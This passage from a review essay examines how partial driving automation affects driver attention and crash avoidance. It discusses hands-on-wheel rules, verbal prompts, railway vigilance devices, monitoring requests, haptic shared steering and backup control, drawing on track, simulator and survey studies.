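The evidence so far concerns an obstacle straight ahead. Holding the wheel may be more useful when the steering fails, because a driver who feels the wheel turn the wrong way may resist by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a track study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green, in which requiring drivers to hold the wheel after they had ignored visual reminders led to more successful responses when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. The crash result is therefore not a good reason to abandon hands-on rules, though it undermines the idea that a driver who obeys them is ready for any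 emergency.

### What drivers are told about the system

If expectations are the problem, describing the system more accurately should help. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin tested this at Virginia Tech with 96 drivers in a modified Infiniti Q50 (*Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, 2021). One version of the automated steering stayed centred in the lane and took most curves by itself. The other wandered from side to side on straight roads and needed the driver's help in curves.

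The researchers also wrote two versions of the training, one for each system. One told drivers that they would probably need to intervene, and the other that they might need to in rare circumstances. Half of the drivers got the training that matched their car, and the rest got the training for the other system. They all drove for about 45 minutes on public roads, then did laps of a test track at 40 mph, sometimes while texting or watching a video.

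On the seventh track trial, each driver faced one of two surprises. For some, a safety driver with hidden controls in the back seat steered the car across the right-hand lane marking. For others, the car ahead swerved, revealing another car that had braked from 40 to 20 mph.

On public roads, drivers who had heard the steering described as highly capable had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time. The difference was the same just before the surprise. Both results only just reached statistical significance, and their confidence intervals run from almost no effect to a ninefold increase in the odds. How well the car steered had no detectable effect on where drivers put their hands.

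Neither the training nor the quality of the steering significantly changed how long the surprise event took to resolve. This result is weaker than it sounds because the cruise control could slow the car for the vehicle ahead without any help, so a driver who did nothing may have judged the system correctly. Russell and colleagues report that several drivers looked straight ahead and didn't brake because they wanted to "see what the car would do".

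The drivers who crashed in Victor's study also seem to have waited for the car to act, but their car did nothing. At first, a driver sees little difference between a car that will respond and one that won't. Each time the car handles a hazard, he learns that waiting works. When it doesn't respond, he loses some of the few seconds he has to act before he can tell.

The surprise made the Virginia drivers more careful for a while, even though the researchers had told them to expect no more planned surprises. Their odds of having their hands off the wheel roughly halved, and when they had a video to watch, the share of time they spent looking away from the road fell by 8 percentage points. However, their trust in the steering did not drop significantly after the surprise, and it rose over the whole session. Drivers can therefore hold the wheel and watch the road more after a scare without changing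 their minds about what the car can do.

### Workload after six weeks

These experiments lasted a few hours at most, whereas owners use their cars for years. In *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0*, McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2024) tested 30 people who were new to partial automation, before and after they used it on their daily commute for six weeks. In both sessions, they drove with and without the automation on two American motorways: Interstate 15, which is fairly straight, and Interstate 80, which has more curves and runs through mountains.

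While driving, the participants responded to a repeated signal as fast as they could. Slower responses suggest that driving takes up more of a person's mental capacity. The researchers also recorded electrical activity in the brain, using one measure linked to workload and another to visual engagement.

Drivers responded more slowly with the automation on than in manual driving, which suggests that supervising it was more work than driving. Practice reduced this extra work, but only on the straighter motorway. The brain recordings did not differ significantly between automated and manual driving, or between the two sessions. McDonnell and colleagues conclude that partial automation did not leave drivers under-aroused or disengaged.

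This result, like Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis, counts against the underload hypothesis. It also partly supports their suggestion that workload may fall once drivers know the system, although workload fell only on the easy road here.

But these measurements of mental effort cannot show whether the participants would have acted in an emergency, because they did not face one. Slower responses could mean that they were working hard to supervise the car, or that they were occupied with something other than the signal. People wearing electrodes and doing a reaction task are also unlikely to behave as they would alone on the way to work. In the month-long field trials of Tesla and Volvo cars, many drivers did more secondary activities as they got used to the automation. Those drivers may have been as capable of staying engaged as McDonnell's participants but chosen not to.

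### How far the track results carry

The largest gap in Victor's experiments is that nobody drove manually. Some manual drivers would probably have hit the obstacle too. At 70 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 61 metres to stop, and the drivers had about 60, though manual drivers would have chosen their own distance from the lead car. Steering round the obstacle takes less room, and 55 of the 76 drivers avoided it, so a crash was far from inevitable. But without a manual comparison, the 28 percent failure rate among supervising drivers doesn't show how many of the crashes the automation caused.

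Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, reports a track experiment that did include manual driving but tested a different kind of automation. Drivers did not have to supervise it, and it prompted them to take over shortly before the hazard came into view, whereas Victor's drivers had to work out for themselves that they needed to act. All of Pipkorn's drivers took over, none collided, and their responses resembled those in manual driving. This suggests that drivers can act well after a period of automation if they are prompted to take over.

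*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* offers a closer comparison. In this simulator study, people met hazards such as pedestrians both while driving and while supervising partial automation. When supervising, they made their first relevant manoeuvre later and left themselves less time before a collision. They first looked at the hazards at about the same time in both conditions. The only significant difference in when they looked involved a pedestrian who never became a threat, and the researchers suspect it was a fluke. Supervising therefore seems to delay action more than it delays looking, as Victor's account would predict. But the supervising drivers had their hands off the wheel, and the experiment cannot show how much this contributed to the delay. The drivers also faced no risk of injury in the simulator.

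The automation's unusual reliability also limits how far Victor's result applies to production systems. Special software steered the test car along a known track behind one other vehicle. Production systems lose lane markings and wander, and drivers who regularly have to correct them may be less inclined to wait for the system to act. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that less precise steering would keep drivers' trust lower and their hands busier. If so, the danger grows as systems improve, which is what Bainbridge argued about industrial plants. The Virginia results give this idea little support so far, because worse steering did not make drivers hold the wheel more or trust the system less. But those drivers used the car for only a few hours.

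It is hard to say whether 28 percent is too high or too low for real roads. Drivers may react faster when their lives are at stake than on a closed track with two researchers in the back, and Volvo employees may trust a Volvo more than other people do. But an owner may go for months, rather than half an hour, without needing to avoid an obstacle himself, and nobody in the back seat keeps reminding him to look up. On real roads too, some drivers with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on an obstacle will drive into it, even when they have been taught that the car won't stop.

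### What a check on hands and eyes can guarantee

A camera that makes drivers look up gives them a chance to see a hazard, and a check that keeps their hands on the wheel saves them the time it takes to reach for it. Neither can show that drivers have recognized the hazard or know that they must avoid it themselves.

Stricter limits on glances away from the road would not ensure that drivers are ready to act. In the last two seconds before the obstacle, 75 of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road, so even a camera system that issued a warning at every glance away would have warned only one driver in that time. It might have helped some of those who looked away a few seconds earlier.

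A driver's behaviour over a whole trip may reveal more than his behaviour at one moment. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis by Tivesten and others of the half-hour before the obstacle, which found three warning signs: looking at the road too little, responding slowly to reminders, and staring ahead with an unusually fixed gaze. The first was the most common, occurring in 70 percent of the drivers who crashed. A car could use the first two signs to identify drivers who need more than another reminder, but a fixed stare would pass a simple gaze check. These patterns come from the same 76 people whose crashes they are meant to explain, so they need testing on new drivers.

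Even a well-tested pattern would show only how likely a driver is to act. Victor and colleagues conclude that carmakers should either build automation that does not depend on the driver or make drivers share control the whole time, so that they cannot mistake whose job it is to avoid an obstacle. The experiments did not test shared control, so they do not show whether it would have prevented the crashes.

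## Questions and acknowledgements that the driver must answer

A car could use questions to check whether a driver has understood the traffic, since his hands and eyes don't show this. Shipman's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* gives an example from a simulator experiment: "Is the vehicle behind you following at a safe distance?" Other prompts are unrelated to driving or only require the driver to press a button, as many train drivers must do throughout a shift.

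### What a response can prove

| Demand | What a correct response shows | How a driver can pass without watching the road |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | He can still make a practised movement | Press it from habit |
| Answer a question unrelated to driving | He is awake and has understood the question | Answer while looking at a phone |
| Answer a question about the traffic | He has probably looked, if he could not have known or guessed the answer | Guess, or answer from memory |

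A driver can fairly easily pass even a question about the traffic without looking. If he guesses at yes-or-no questions, he gets about half of them right, and if the answer is usually yes, he does better by always saying yes. Less predictable answers would make guessing harder. But the car can mark an answer only if its sensors have supplied the correct one, so it can check whether the driver has noticed a stopped lorry only if it has detected the lorry itself. It therefore cannot test him on the hazards its sensors miss, which are the ones for which partial automation relies on him most.

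A question may still be useful if it rouses the driver or makes them look up. Nearly all experiments on prompts in cars test for these effects, not whether an answer proves the driver is attentive. Railways have more experience using a response as proof of attention.

### Railway vigilance devices

In the German system, called Sifa, the train driver holds down one of several controls. If he lets go for more than 5 seconds, the emergency brake comes on, so the train stops if he collapses away from the controls. A driver who slumps onto a pedal would keep it pressed, so drivers must also release the control briefly at least every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a lamp lights at 30 seconds, a horn sounds at 32.5, and the train stops automatically at 35. Peter and colleagues, at a medical clinic in Marburg, call this requirement a paced secondary task. The driver can release the control in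 his own rhythm without waiting for the lamp.

*The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives* (Haworth, Regan and Larsson, 2000) reviewed a similar device after two freight trains collided in New South Wales in 1997. It required a crew member to press a button at least once every 60 seconds. Otherwise a light flashed, then a bell rang, and the brakes came on if nobody responded. The crew passed stop signals but kept acknowledging the device until a collision was inevitable. The inquiry named the driver's inattentiveness as the cause.

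Haworth and colleagues concluded that crews could operate the device largely without conscious attention. This is unsurprising, since one press a minute adds up to 480 in an eight-hour shift. The review also criticized the location and colour of the lights and the way the device used lights and sounds. Its recommended improvements would make a repeat less likely but would not rule it out. Haworth and colleagues looked for ways to improve the device because technology that would prevent collisions directly was not considered feasible across the state's network.

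Accident reports show that a crew can keep responding correctly to a vigilance device while missing the signals that matter most. But the reports include only the failures, because there is no crash or inquiry when a bell wakes a driver who has nodded off. One collision therefore doesn't show that the devices are useless.

Vigilance devices can also miss microsleeps, which last a few seconds. TAIC, New Zealand's transport accident investigator, asked the operator Tranz Rail to revise its device to protect better against them, and the company agreed. Leach, head of human factors at the British rail-safety body RSSB, points out that people may not know they have had a microsleep. He cites the tram that derailed in Croydon in 2016, killing seven passengers and injuring 61. Investigators thought the driver might have lost awareness after a microsleep.

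If the light flashes once every 60 seconds and a driver presses the button only when it flashes, a 5-second sleep at a random moment will overlap with a flash about one time in twelve. In the other eleven cases, he wakes before the next flash, and the device records him as attentive.

Such a device would be less useful and riskier in a car than in a train. Signals can warn a train driver well before he has to stop, whereas a car driver may have three seconds to avoid an obstacle. To catch a lapse that short, the device would have to make drivers press the button every few seconds, and the movement would soon become automatic. Stopping the vehicle when the driver fails to respond is also more dangerous in a car, because signals are meant to keep other trains away from a stopped train, but no such system protects a car stopped on a motorway. Train drivers are also trained, and their company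 can discipline them for using a phone. Most car drivers have no employer watching them, so a device that fails to hold a train driver's attention is unlikely to hold theirs.

### Questions unrelated to driving

Answering a simple question takes more than pressing a button, because the driver has to listen and think. Scott Mishler, Jing Chen and their colleagues tested such questions on 117 students who supervised simulated partial automation for 45 minutes. According to Rice University's *New Rice U. research finds verbal prompts can make semi-automated driving safer*, the students' attention declined during the drive. Asking eight easy questions at random times, such as whether January is the first month of the year, led to faster and better responses to hazards.

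The benefit probably lasted longer than the questions. If each one held a student's attention for ten seconds, the eight questions would take up only 3 percent of the drive. Unless the hazards came straight after the questions, the interruptions must have left the students more alert for a while, as the telephone call did for Mackworth's participants. That would fit the underload hypothesis and the boredom theories equally well.

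Other researchers have tried longer exchanges to counter passive fatigue, the tiredness that comes from monotony and having too little to do. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarizes several of these experiments. In one simulator experiment, Bier and colleagues compared people who answered trivia questions about the drive, people with a co-driver, and a control group. The trivia and the co-driver both delayed signs of fatigue, and the trivia kept people more engaged over time.

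Mahajan and colleagues played recorded speech to drivers every three minutes during a half-hour drive at Level 3. These drivers were less sleepy than those who heard no speech, and they had no microsleeps. In a follow-up study, drivers who heard the recordings were 39 percent more likely to take over successfully. But the recordings included hazard alerts and mock reminders as well as general conversation, so the conversation may have contributed little to the better takeovers.

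Cockram and colleagues tested the idea on a closed rural track, with 40 people in a Level 3 prototype. The participants watched videos for about half an hour and then sat through seven uneventful three-minute laps with nothing to do. On the sixth lap, 25 of them had a two-minute conversation with a voice agent built on a large language model, which asked questions such as what they could see around them. The other 15 continued in silence. People who talked to the agent found it helpful for staying vigilant. Everyone had to take over driving on the last lap, but Cockram and colleagues did not analyse how well they did, so the experiment does not show whether the conversation prepared them to act.

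Hecht, Zhou and Bengler (2022), in *How to Keep Drivers Attentive during Level 2 Automation?*, tested whether drivers acted and found no benefit from showing them messages. Their 32 participants spent 45 minutes in a simulator, partly at Level 2 and partly at Level 4, which does not need supervision. At Level 2, one group saw a short message with an emoticon on the head-up display every three minutes. The messages, which needed no answer, stressed safety, presented supervision as teamwork, or reminded drivers that they could do other things later.

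Drivers without the messages looked at the road less and did more secondary activities as time went on, while drivers with the messages did not change. At the end, the car silently began to follow a line of tar instead of the lane markings, leaving drivers about seven seconds to react before it hit a parked vehicle. The messages had no detectable effect on how they reacted. With only 32 people in two groups, Hecht and colleagues could easily have missed a modest benefit. The scenario may also have hidden one, because the car struck a kerb about three seconds before the crash and the simulator jolted the seat. The jolt would have alerted drivers who were looking away, making the two groups' reactions more alike.

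### Questions about the traffic

In *Awaking the disengaged* (2025), Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng, psychologists at North Carolina State University, compared questions about driving with everyday questions. They ran two simulator experiments, each with 24 participants who made six drives with partial automation. Two drives included questions about the traffic or the speed limit, two included everyday questions, such as whether the participant had eaten breakfast, and two had no questions. Each question appeared as text after a beep. Participants had to take over at some point in every drive, and they received a notification to do so on one of the two drives of each type.

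In the first experiment, participants were free to do other things. Answering driving-related questions and receiving the takeover notification each improved their monitoring and their takeovers. Shipman reports that everyday questions also led to better takeovers than no questions. The paper's abstract reports a benefit only from the driving-related questions, so the benefit of everyday ones is less certain. Neither account gives the size of the improvements, and a statistically significant improvement can still be too small to matter on the road.

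In the second experiment, Bai and Feng offered participants money to solve anagrams on a phone during the drives. Takeovers got worse in all conditions, and the questions made almost no difference.

The second experiment is closer to how drivers use their own phones. A driver with nothing else to do loses little by answering a question about the speed limit and may welcome the diversion, but a driver who is texting would rather get back to the conversation. If prompts help only the idle driver, they fail with the one who is more likely to miss a hazard. The opportunity-cost model predicts this result, because the question doesn't make supervision more rewarding than the phone.

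Feng suggests another explanation, that the anagrams overloaded the participants. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the anagrams were difficult and participants were also paid for them. If overload is the problem, drivers might respond to an easier question or a louder beep. If drivers prefer the phone, the car would have to impose some consequence for ignoring the road, or prevent them from using the phone. An experiment that paid one group for an easy task and gave another a hard task without pay could help distinguish the two explanations.

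The second experiment may exaggerate how badly prompts fail. Participants earned money for anagrams but faced no physical danger if they missed a hazard, so they had more reason to attend to the phone than they would on a real road. The first experiment may overstate how well questions work, because its participants met them during a few simulated drives, when the questions were still new. A commuter would hear much the same questions for years, and Bai and Feng did not test whether drivers would keep looking before answering.

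### Requests to look before a possible takeover

A car can also prompt the driver to look at the road without requiring a spoken reply. This prompt, called a monitoring request, comes before it is certain that the driver will need to take over. *Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested monitoring requests with 41 people in a driving simulator in Munich and included 38 of them in the analysis. Participants played *Angry Birds* or *Candy Crush* on a tablet while the car drove itself through rural and urban areas.

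On one drive, a voice said "Please monitor" 12 seconds before each zebra crossing, while the automation kept working. If pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request followed seven seconds later, leaving five seconds before a collision. On another drive, participants got only the takeover request. Each drive had five crossings, two of them with pedestrians, and half the participants started with each system. The times in the table are measured from when the first pedestrian became visible.

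| Average | Takeover request only | Monitoring request first |
|---|---|---|
| Hand on the wheel | 2.6 s after | 0.4 s before |
| Start of braking | 2.3 s after | 1.9 s after |
| Smallest time left before a collision | 2.6 s | 2.8 s |

Drivers began braking 0.44 seconds earlier with the monitoring request. Lu and colleagues calculate that this much extra time braking hard would slow the car by another 13 km/h. The gain may be slightly smaller, because their separate braking times for the first and second crossings with pedestrians imply a difference of about 0.36 seconds.

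On average, the participants looked up 1.9 seconds after the monitoring request, and nobody took longer than 3.8 seconds. When the takeover request came, they had their eyes on the road in 61 of 68 cases. In the other seven, they had looked up and then gone back to their game. They braked unnecessarily at only one of the 114 crossings without pedestrians. They rated their workload lower with the monitoring request, and 31 of the 38 preferred that system.

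On a third drive, the monitoring request came as usual, but no takeover request followed when pedestrians appeared. Three of the 38 participants (8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 21 percent) hit the pedestrians, with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. In interviews afterwards, all three said they had relied on the takeover request. They had learned to wait for the car's signal, much as the drivers in Victor's experiments had waited for the car to act.

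The other 35 braked about half a second later than they had at their second crossing with a takeover request. Lu and colleagues also attribute this delay to over-reliance, but on the earlier drive a sharp double beep had sounded just as the pedestrian appeared. Most people would brake later without such a beep, however little they relied on it. Comparison with a group that had never had takeover requests would have shown how much of the delay came from reliance.

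These participants were allowed to play games, and between crossings they looked at the road only about 17 percent of the time. For them, a monitoring request was a temporary move from Level 3 to Level 2. A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, so if he is asked to watch at zebra crossings, he could conclude that he may look elsewhere between them. The requests also work only at places that a map can mark in advance, so they would not warn a driver about a child who runs out between parked cars.

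Asking drivers to hold the wheel as well as watch the road may help. In an earlier simulator study by Gold and others, which Lu and colleagues summarize, drivers who did both after a monitoring request took over sooner than those who only watched, and fewer of them failed to intervene. Victor's drivers steered no sooner when they had to hold the wheel throughout, but they had no signal to take hold of it in case something was about to happen.

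### Timing and false demands

A regular schedule is the easiest to learn. Drivers seem to have learned the sequence of wheel reminders within weeks, and Hecht's messages every three minutes would be just as easy to anticipate. With random timing, which Mishler used, drivers can never be sure that no question is coming, but they may still stop paying attention between questions and wait for the sound.

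A commuter would also soon know every zebra crossing where his car asked him to look, and nearly all the requests would be unnecessary. In Lu's study, two of every five monitoring requests led to a takeover. If a car instead made ten requests each working day and the driver had to act once a month, he would get about 200 requests for every one that required action. Tijerina and colleagues, cited by Lu's group, found that drivers responded less to frequent notifications that rarely required them to do anything, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues raise the same concern in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*.

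Drivers come to depend on a signal that is always right, so making the requests more accurate would not remove the problem. The three drivers who hit pedestrians had received a takeover request at every earlier hazard. Lu and colleagues suggest varying how often a monitoring request is followed by a takeover request, to see how this affects trust, but nobody yet knows what ratio would keep drivers both responsive and sceptical.

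A prompt can also take attention away from the road at the wrong moment. Drivers have to look down to read a text question on the dashboard, and they have to check the mirror to answer a question about the car behind, while the car in front may be braking. Three of the four usability experts Hecht and colleagues consulted preferred messages on the head-up display, so that drivers could read them without looking away from the road. The fourth worried about overloading the display and preferred speech. But speech can also distract, as listening for the telephone did in Mackworth's experiment.

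*Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* (Mehrotra, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviews 96 papers on how cars alert drivers. It cites evidence that warnings from assistance systems annoy some drivers so much that they drive worse, while other drivers ignore the warnings completely. The guidelines it collects recommend sound to attract attention, especially when the matter is urgent, and visual displays for details that drivers can take in at their own pace. A question about the traffic fits neither recommendation well, because it is detailed but needs an answer soon.

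A car could postpone its questions in heavy traffic or near a junction. Cockram and colleagues instructed their voice agent to pause if the driver seemed busy and to stop if it became a distraction. But a car can postpone a question only for a hazard it has detected. It might ask about the speed limit just as the driver notices a stopped lorry that the sensors have missed.

A driver who sees a hazard while the car is asking a question should ignore the question and brake. If the car treated his late answer as inattention and escalated, it would penalize him for responding to the hazard first, and after a few penalties he might learn to answer before braking. A missed answer should therefore count against a driver only if other evidence, such as a long look away from the road, also suggests that he was not paying attention.

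## Leaving part of the driving to the driver

Wheel sensors, gaze cameras and questions all check whether a driver is attentive while the car drives. The alternative is to leave the driver some work that affects where the car goes. Steering suits this better than gear shifting, since a car drifts within its lane even on a nearly straight motorway.

### When the driver turns the wheel

Suppose a driver using lane centering wants to move over a little within his lane as he passes a lorry running close to the lane line. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes how four systems responded in tests. Tesla's Autopilot stopped steering, and the driver had to switch it on again. General Motors' Super Cruise also stopped, and resumed only once the driver had returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering, sometimes after a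 lag. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist had cooperative steering, so they kept helping while the driver chose his position in the lane.

*DEV* (Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) distinguishes traded control, in which driver and car do the same task at different times, from shared control, in which they do it at the same time. One advantage of traded control is that only one of them steers at any moment. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) cites the argument that switching the support off prevents mode confusion, as when a driver believes the support is off and the wheel then moves by itself.

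But if lane centering switches off whenever the driver steers, he has to reactivate it each time he moves away from a lorry, and he may learn to leave the wheel alone. For this reason, IIHS's *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024), a protocol for rating cars, specifies lane centering that encourages drivers to share the steering.

### How two torques share one wheel

Cooperative steering permits the driver to steer but does not need him to. Haptic shared control goes further: the system pushes gently on the wheel the whole time, and the driver feels the push and can add to it or resist it. Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, describe the system as turning the steering it wants into extra torque on the wheel. In a simplified form:

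torque on the wheel = driver's torque + K × (angle the system wants − actual angle)

K is the stiffness of the support, in newton metres per degree. If K is 0.5 and the driver holds the wheel 3 degrees to the left of the system's target angle, he has to apply 1.5 newton metres of torque. If K is zero, he is driving manually. If K is very large, the car has ordinary lane centering, except that he can barely move the wheel.

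The choice of K is a compromise. Zwaan and colleagues report that a stiffer wheel helps drivers perform better but makes them fight the system harder and like it less. Mueller and colleagues report that owners have the same complaint about some production cars whose system stays on while the driver steers. Some carmakers therefore make the wheel resist at first and then yield quickly as the driver keeps turning.

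Sharing control also changes how drivers take over. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, compared haptic shared control with a scheme in which drivers pressed a button to take over. Under shared control, they only had to tense or relax their muscles. A driver in doubt can therefore take a little more of the steering without first deciding that the automation has failed.

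### What owners say they would do

Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 American owners online between August 2023 and March 2024, with about 315 for each of the four systems. Owners watched three videos filmed from a car like their own, with the automation on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup and trailer that were touching the nearest lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car passed them. Owners then said whether they would steer and how many hands they would have on the wheel.

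Owners of cars with cooperative steering were 40 percent less likely than other owners to say they would keep both hands off the wheel beside the steady pickup, and 48 percent less likely beside the swerving one. The 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 9 to 61 percent and 22 to 67 percent. The two groups showed no detectable difference on the clear road.

| Percentage who would have no hands on the wheel | Cooperative steering | Hands-free driving allowed | Clear road | Steady pickup | Swerving pickup |
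|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | No | No | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| General Motors | No | Yes | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Ford | Yes | Yes | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Nissan | Yes | No | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Few owners of any brand would have kept their hands off the wheel, so these relative differences amount to only 4 or 5 people in every hundred. The pattern holds whether or not the system allows hands-free driving. Among owners of hands-free systems, fewer Ford owners than General Motors owners would have kept their hands off the wheel beside the pickups. Among owners of systems that require hands on the wheel, fewer Nissan owners than Tesla owners would have done so.

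Owners with cooperative steering were also 26 to 36 percent more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, depending on the video. But they also said this more often about driving without the automation. On the clear road, 27 percent of Ford owners and 29 percent of Nissan owners said they would keep to one side when driving manually, compared with 16 percent of Tesla owners and 19 percent of General Motors owners. Mueller and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but it suggests that the owners differed in ways unrelated to lane centering.

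The survey compares brands, and people choose their brand, so Tesla buyers may simply trust automation more than Nissan buyers do. Respondents watched a half-minute video and said what they would do, so the survey didn't measure what they do on the road.

Most owners in all four groups also believed that their system stayed on while they steered, but the Tesla and General Motors systems switched off. If cooperative steering affects behaviour, it seems to do so through habit rather than through what owners know about their cars. Mueller's suggested explanation is that repeatedly reactivating a system is "a pain". This is plausible, but owners who often had to reactivate their system might be expected to remember that it switches off.

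### What happens when the support stops

If shared steering keeps drivers involved, they should cope well when the support fails. A driving-simulator experiment with 32 people tested this. They steered along a gently curving road with no traffic while the car held 100 km/h, and responded to red squares on the screen. Each person drove once without support and once with each of four kinds of haptic support. Near the end of each supported drive, the support cut out without warning just before a bend.

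The table gives each driver's largest distance from the middle of the lane, averaged across drivers, in a bend with the support working and in an identical bend just after the support stopped.

| Support | Working | Just after it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Only when the car was heading more than 0.5 m off centre | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| The same, but continuing until the car was nearly centred | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
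| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, at double strength | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

The more the support helped, the worse people steered just after it stopped. This after-effect was statistically clear only for the double-strength version, and it faded within seconds. The average driver still stayed in the lane, because a 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side.

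The torque formula suggests why the after-effect occurs. When the support ends, a driver who has been pushing against it suddenly meets no resistance, so the wheel turns further than he meant. A driver who has let the system supply most of the torque now supplies too little to follow the bend. In the experiment, people who had been pushing harder against the continuous support strayed further towards the inside of the bend in the three seconds after it ended.

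Support that acts only near the edge of the lane avoids the problem, because the driver does nearly all the steering. But drivers found the simplest version less pleasant than continuous support, and some called it annoying and hard to interpret.

The experiment also shows a weakness of shared control as a way to keep drivers involved. If a driver had let go of the wheel, the double-strength system would have kept the car an average of 16 cm from the middle of the lane, compared with 23 cm for people steering without help. Some drivers did almost let go. Drivers can find out that a system this capable doesn't need them. To make their steering necessary, engineers would have to weaken the support until the car drifts without it, but then the car would also drift when a driver fell asleep.

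No one in this experiment used ordinary lane centering, so it does not show whether drivers who share the steering respond better to a failure than drivers who only supervise. An experiment by Endsley and Kiris, described in a 2019 review by Cabrall and colleagues, gives indirect support for the idea that they do. People responded more slowly just after automation failed than when working manually, but the delay was smaller when the task had been only partly automated.

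A driver who feels the wheel go slack also knows at once that something has changed. An obstacle like the one in Victor's track experiments gives no such signal, but shared control might still reduce the expectation mismatch if constant steering reminds the driver that avoiding obstacles is his job.

### Handing the steering back for a few minutes

A car could instead return the whole task to the driver now and then. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried this in 1996 with people monitoring an automated task. According to the review by Cabrall and colleagues, people who temporarily did the task by hand monitored it better afterwards than those whose task stayed automated throughout.

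Whether the method is practical depends on how long the improvement lasts, which the review does not report. If the benefit of a manual period faded as fast as attention does in laboratory vigilance tests, drivers would have to steer several times an hour. Two minutes of steering after every 15 minutes of automation would take up about 12 percent of a journey.

Much shorter cycles also cause problems. Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched people between manual and automated control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles, but only by working harder and giving priority to one part of the job. The researchers concluded that very short cycles disrupt performance when people have several tasks, as drivers usually do.

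Merat and colleagues (2014) tested the idea in a driving simulator. The car returned control either at fixed intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time, and drivers controlled the car better when the intervals were fixed. Predictability may have helped by letting them prepare. But the other condition was designed to return control to drivers who were looking away, so they would probably have driven worse whatever the timing.

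This result measures how well drivers resumed steering when the car made them, and does not show that they would notice a failure ten minutes later. Once drivers know the schedule, they may even relax between their turns at steering. Any time the car returns control, the driver may not be ready, so a car that does this frequently needs a way to keep steering if the driver doesn't respond.

### Six ways to approach the problem

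Shared steering and manual periods are two of many proposals for keeping people engaged. Cabrall and colleagues sorted the proposals into six solution areas. Three raters then judged which areas each of 34 publications favoured, giving one point to a first choice and half a point to a second.

| Solution area | Example in a car | Points | Publications addressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid supervision | Don't sell automation that the driver must watch | 3 | Under about 5% |
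| Reduce the amount of supervision | Limit how long the automation stays on | 33.5 | About 50% |
| Change how supervision feels | Share the steering | 5.5 | Under about 20% |
| Train, select or reward people | Teach drivers the system's limits, or reward attentive driving | 23.5 | About 50% |
| Support the driver's thinking | Show clearly what the automation is doing | 34 | About 70% or more |
| Use the road and the task | Show how the gap to the car ahead is changing | 32 | About 70% or more |

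These figures count recommendations and don't measure whether the recommended approaches worked. Only two of the publications were about cars, while many concerned drones, aircraft or power plants, whose operators are usually trained professionals. All three raters made the same first choice for only 6 of the 34 publications.

The low score for avoiding supervision is especially misleading. Cabrall and colleagues searched for work on keeping attention or engagement in "supervisory control", so they were unlikely to find researchers who wanted to abolish it. Yet they cite Banks and colleagues, who watched videos of people using Autopilot on public roads and concluded that a person should either drive, with help in steering or speed but not both, or have no part in the driving. The review also names Ford and Waymo as companies that had chosen to skip automation needing constant supervision,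 though Ford has since sold BlueCruise, which does need it.

The third area includes a suggestion from the design researcher Donald Norman that a car could control itself precisely while feeling loose and wobbly to the driver, who would then take more care. In the Virginia experiment, however, drivers did not hold the wheel more when the automation actually wandered. Norman's idea would also involve deceiving the driver, which Cabrall and colleagues acknowledge some people might consider unethical.

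### Automation that backs up the driver

Another way to avoid having the driver supervise the automation is to reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the automation steps in when the driver is distracted. This gives each the role it does better, since a computer's monitoring does not get worse during long waits. Automatic emergency braking already works roughly like this, but it responds only to the danger, not to the driver's state.

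Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested the arrangement with 91 students in a desktop simulator. Each student drove for less than three minutes while doing a number-memory task on a laptop to one side. Some supervised automation, with or without a hand on the wheel. Others drove manually. The rest drove with a backup that took over either whenever an eye tracker found them looking away, or only when they were looking away and the car was about to leave the road or hit something. A fallen tree appeared about 5 seconds ahead, and later a stalled motorcycle about 2 seconds ahead. The supervised automation did not respond to either.

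Students who supervised the automation were distracted about 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for manual drivers and 54 percent for those with the backup. The supervisors failed to respond to an obstacle in 16 of 52 encounters. The experimenter judged that students with the backup had not noticed the obstacle or not tried to avoid it in 3 of 102 encounters.

The backup nevertheless performed badly. Cars with the backup hit an obstacle 45 times, while the 12 manual drivers, who had the same distracting task, hit nothing in 24 encounters. In 19 of the 45 collisions, the student was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. Another 18 involved malfunctions. A programming error had doubled the time limits, so students who looked up had to watch the road for 4 seconds before they could drive, but they had only 2 seconds to avoid the motorcycle.

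The collision figures also complicate the researchers' conclusion that the backup could safely wait until the driver was distracted and there was a danger. Students with that version had 33 collisions in 50 encounters, while those whose backup responded to distraction alone had 12 in 52. However, the second group's cars slowed down so often that they had covered an average of only 1.9 km when the recording ended. At the automated cars' speed, the motorcycle appeared after about 2.3 km, so many of these students probably never reached it.

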